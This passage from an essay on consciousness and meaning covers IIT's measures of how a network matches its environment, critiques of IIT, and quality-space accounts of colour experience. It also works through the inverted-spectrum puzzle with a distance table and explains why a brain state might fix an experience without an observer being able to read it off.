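Suppose one stimulus triggers components *a* and *b* with values 3 and 1, and the next triggers *b* and *c* with values 2 and 4. Then *D* is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. A series scores highly if it triggers a lot of structure and the structures differ from one another.

"Matching" is the average *D* for series of stimuli from the environment minus the average *D* for random series (noise) of the same length. If random series averaged 6 in the example, the difference would be 3. A long enough random series includes every possible stimulus, which would eliminate the difference, so the definition uses whichever stretch of the series gives the largest difference.

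Mayner and colleagues ran 32 trials of four stimuli in each environment. Network B1 matched an environment full of segments better than one full of centred odd patterns, and network B2 did the reverse. They had designed each network for its environment, so the result demonstrates that the measure behaves as intended. They had also supplied the words "segment" and "centred odd". The measure gives one number for how well a network matches an environment, which doesn't identify what any particular structure means.

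Researchers estimate differentiation in real brains from how varied the recorded activity is. In an fMRI study that Mayner and colleagues cite, cortical activity was more varied when people watched a film than when they watched television noise, and more varied when the film was in order than when it was scrambled. That fits IIT, but many other theories would also predict that films engage more of the brain than noise does.

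Critics have mostly objected to IIT's account of consciousness, on which its account of meaning depends. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that IIT would make a large enough grid of simple logic gates more conscious than a person. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues objected that a network with feedback can be replaced by one without it that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. IIT counts only the first as conscious, though both would give the same answers to every question about their experience. Mayner and colleagues accept something similar for computers, which they think may soon behave as we do without anything meaning anything to them. If so, no test that relies on behaviour or speech could show that IIT had assigned the right meanings.

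### Red's place among the colours

Structuralists about experience also look for meaning in relations, but in relations among experiences. To most people, red looks more like orange than like green. Lässig attributes to Holger Lyre, and to Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig, the view that such relations make an experience the kind it is and that relations among brain states mirror them. The geometry of the brain states could then determine what each one is an experience of.

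In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, Fleming and Shea separate the claim that a colour experience is nothing more than a position in a "quality space" from the weaker claim that experiences can be mapped in one. Researchers can make the map by asking people which of three colours is the odd one out and turning the answers into a table of distances. The map is useful whether or not the stronger claim is true. Researchers can decode colours from activity in two of the brain's visual areas, V1 and V4, but the distances between activity patterns match how similar the colours look only in V4. This suggests that V4 is part of the basis of colour experience and V1 isn't.

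Fleming and Shea also distinguish two ways the space might affect experience. People may experience only the relations among colours they are seeing now, or the whole space may affect what each colour is like, so that red would look different to someone who lost the ability to experience blue. On the second view, a creature that could only ever experience one kind of flash wouldn't experience it as any particular colour. Similarly, Huggett thought that a hand alone in the universe would be neither left nor right.

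Lässig objects that experiences a person might have had can't determine the one she is having. Fleming and Shea think experiments could help decide, for example by changing one part of the space with brain stimulation or training and testing whether experiences in another part change too.

### Could your red be my green?

It is an old puzzle whether two people could use colour words in the same way while one experiences green whenever the other experiences red. The similarities between colours would not reveal the difference if colour space had a symmetry that exchanged red and green, but they might if it has no such symmetry.

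Suppose Ann's experiences of red, yellow, green and blue are these distances apart: red and yellow 4, yellow and green 3, green and blue 5, blue and red 6, red and green 7, and yellow and blue 8. Ben has the same four kinds of experience, but red things give him the experience that green things give Ann, and green things give him the experience that red things give her.

| Objects compared | Distance for Ann | Distance for Ben |
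|---|---|---|
| Tomato and banana | 4 | 3 |
| Grass and banana | 3 | 4 |
| Tomato and sky | 6 | 5 |
| Grass and sky | 5 | 6 |
| Tomato and grass | 7 | 7 |
| Banana and sky | 8 | 8 |

Ann finds that a banana looks more like grass than like a tomato, and Ben finds the opposite. They could discover this difference just by talking. Because all six distances between the four experiences are different, they could discover any other rearrangement of the experiences the same way.

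Real colours are asymmetrical too. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so someone who saw the two swapped should disagree with the rest of us about which is lighter. But ordinary differences in how people answer might hide a small asymmetry.

In *Is My "Red" Your "Red"?*, Genji Kawakita and colleagues tested how well colour similarities match across people. They collected similarity judgements for 93 colours and gave a program the resulting distances without specifying which colour in one group corresponded to which in another. The program looked for the pairing that best preserved the distances, as Schnaus and colleagues did with pictures and words. For groups of people with typical colour vision, it generally paired each colour with itself. It couldn't align the judgements of colour-blind people with those of people with typical colour vision.

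This is good evidence that typical colour space is asymmetrical enough for its colours to be identified by their relations to one another, and that people with typical vision largely share that space. The study compared groups, so averaging could have hidden a few people with exchanged colours. The result for colour-blind people shows that the method can fail when experiences are related differently, which makes its success among people with typical vision more informative.

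A lopsided space rules out inversions that rearrange the same experiences, but not those that replace them with others that have the same structure. Ben might have four kinds of experience that Ann has never had, with the same six distances among them, and the two would still agree about every comparison. Similarly, a list of temperatures can match a list of salaries in exactly one way without being about salaries.

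A structuralist replies that if Ben's experiences have all the same relations as Ann's, they are the same experiences. That resolves the puzzle, but the similarity judgements don't establish it, because someone who believes in a hidden difference predicts the same judgements. A structuralist also needs colour space to be asymmetrical. If exchanging red and green left every relation unchanged, the two would have the same place in the structure, and it would be hard to say what made one of them red and the other green.

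### Fixed, but not readable

Even if all these difficulties have answers and the brain's present state does fix the content of experience, an observer who knew that state completely might still not know what the person was experiencing.

Write *R* for the brain state, *I* for the content and *T* for the correct theory of how one determines the other. Someone who knows *R* and *T* can work out *I*, at least in principle, so H(*I*|*R*,*T*) = 0. For someone who doesn't know *T*, the remaining uncertainty about the content can be as large as their uncertainty about the theory, though no larger:

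H(*I*|*R*) ≤ H(*T*|*R*)

If two theories are equally likely, and one implies that a certain state is an experience of red while the other implies green, the observer has one bit of uncertainty that a better brain scanner wouldn't reduce. Lässig's measure of ambiguity can therefore be zero for an observer with the right theory and well above zero for one without it, even though the brain is the same.

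Knowing the theory may not be enough in practice either. B1 has only 13 units, whereas a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. Those 13 units still form 8,191 groups, each of which might contribute a distinction, and the distinctions can be related in far more ways than that. Mayner and colleagues couldn't compute the whole structure with every unit off, but they found 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations in a sample of it.

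People can be wrong even about their own experiences. Horgan and Tienson distinguish having an experience from forming a judgement about it. Some animals may have experiences with definite content but be unable to think about that content. A brain state could therefore determine what someone's experience represents without giving anyone, including her, infallible knowledge of it.

To find the right theory, researchers have to start with people who can report what they experience. They identified V4 as a likely basis for colour experience by comparing its activity with people's judgements of how similar colours look, and they knew which colours they had shown. A theory built this way might then apply to people who can't speak. Mayner and colleagues suggest that measures of differentiation could help to show whether someone who has lost the ability to communicate still finds meaning in what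 she sees or hears. If her brain's responses varied much more during a film than during noise, that would be some evidence that she does, but her doctors still wouldn't know what she thought the film was about.
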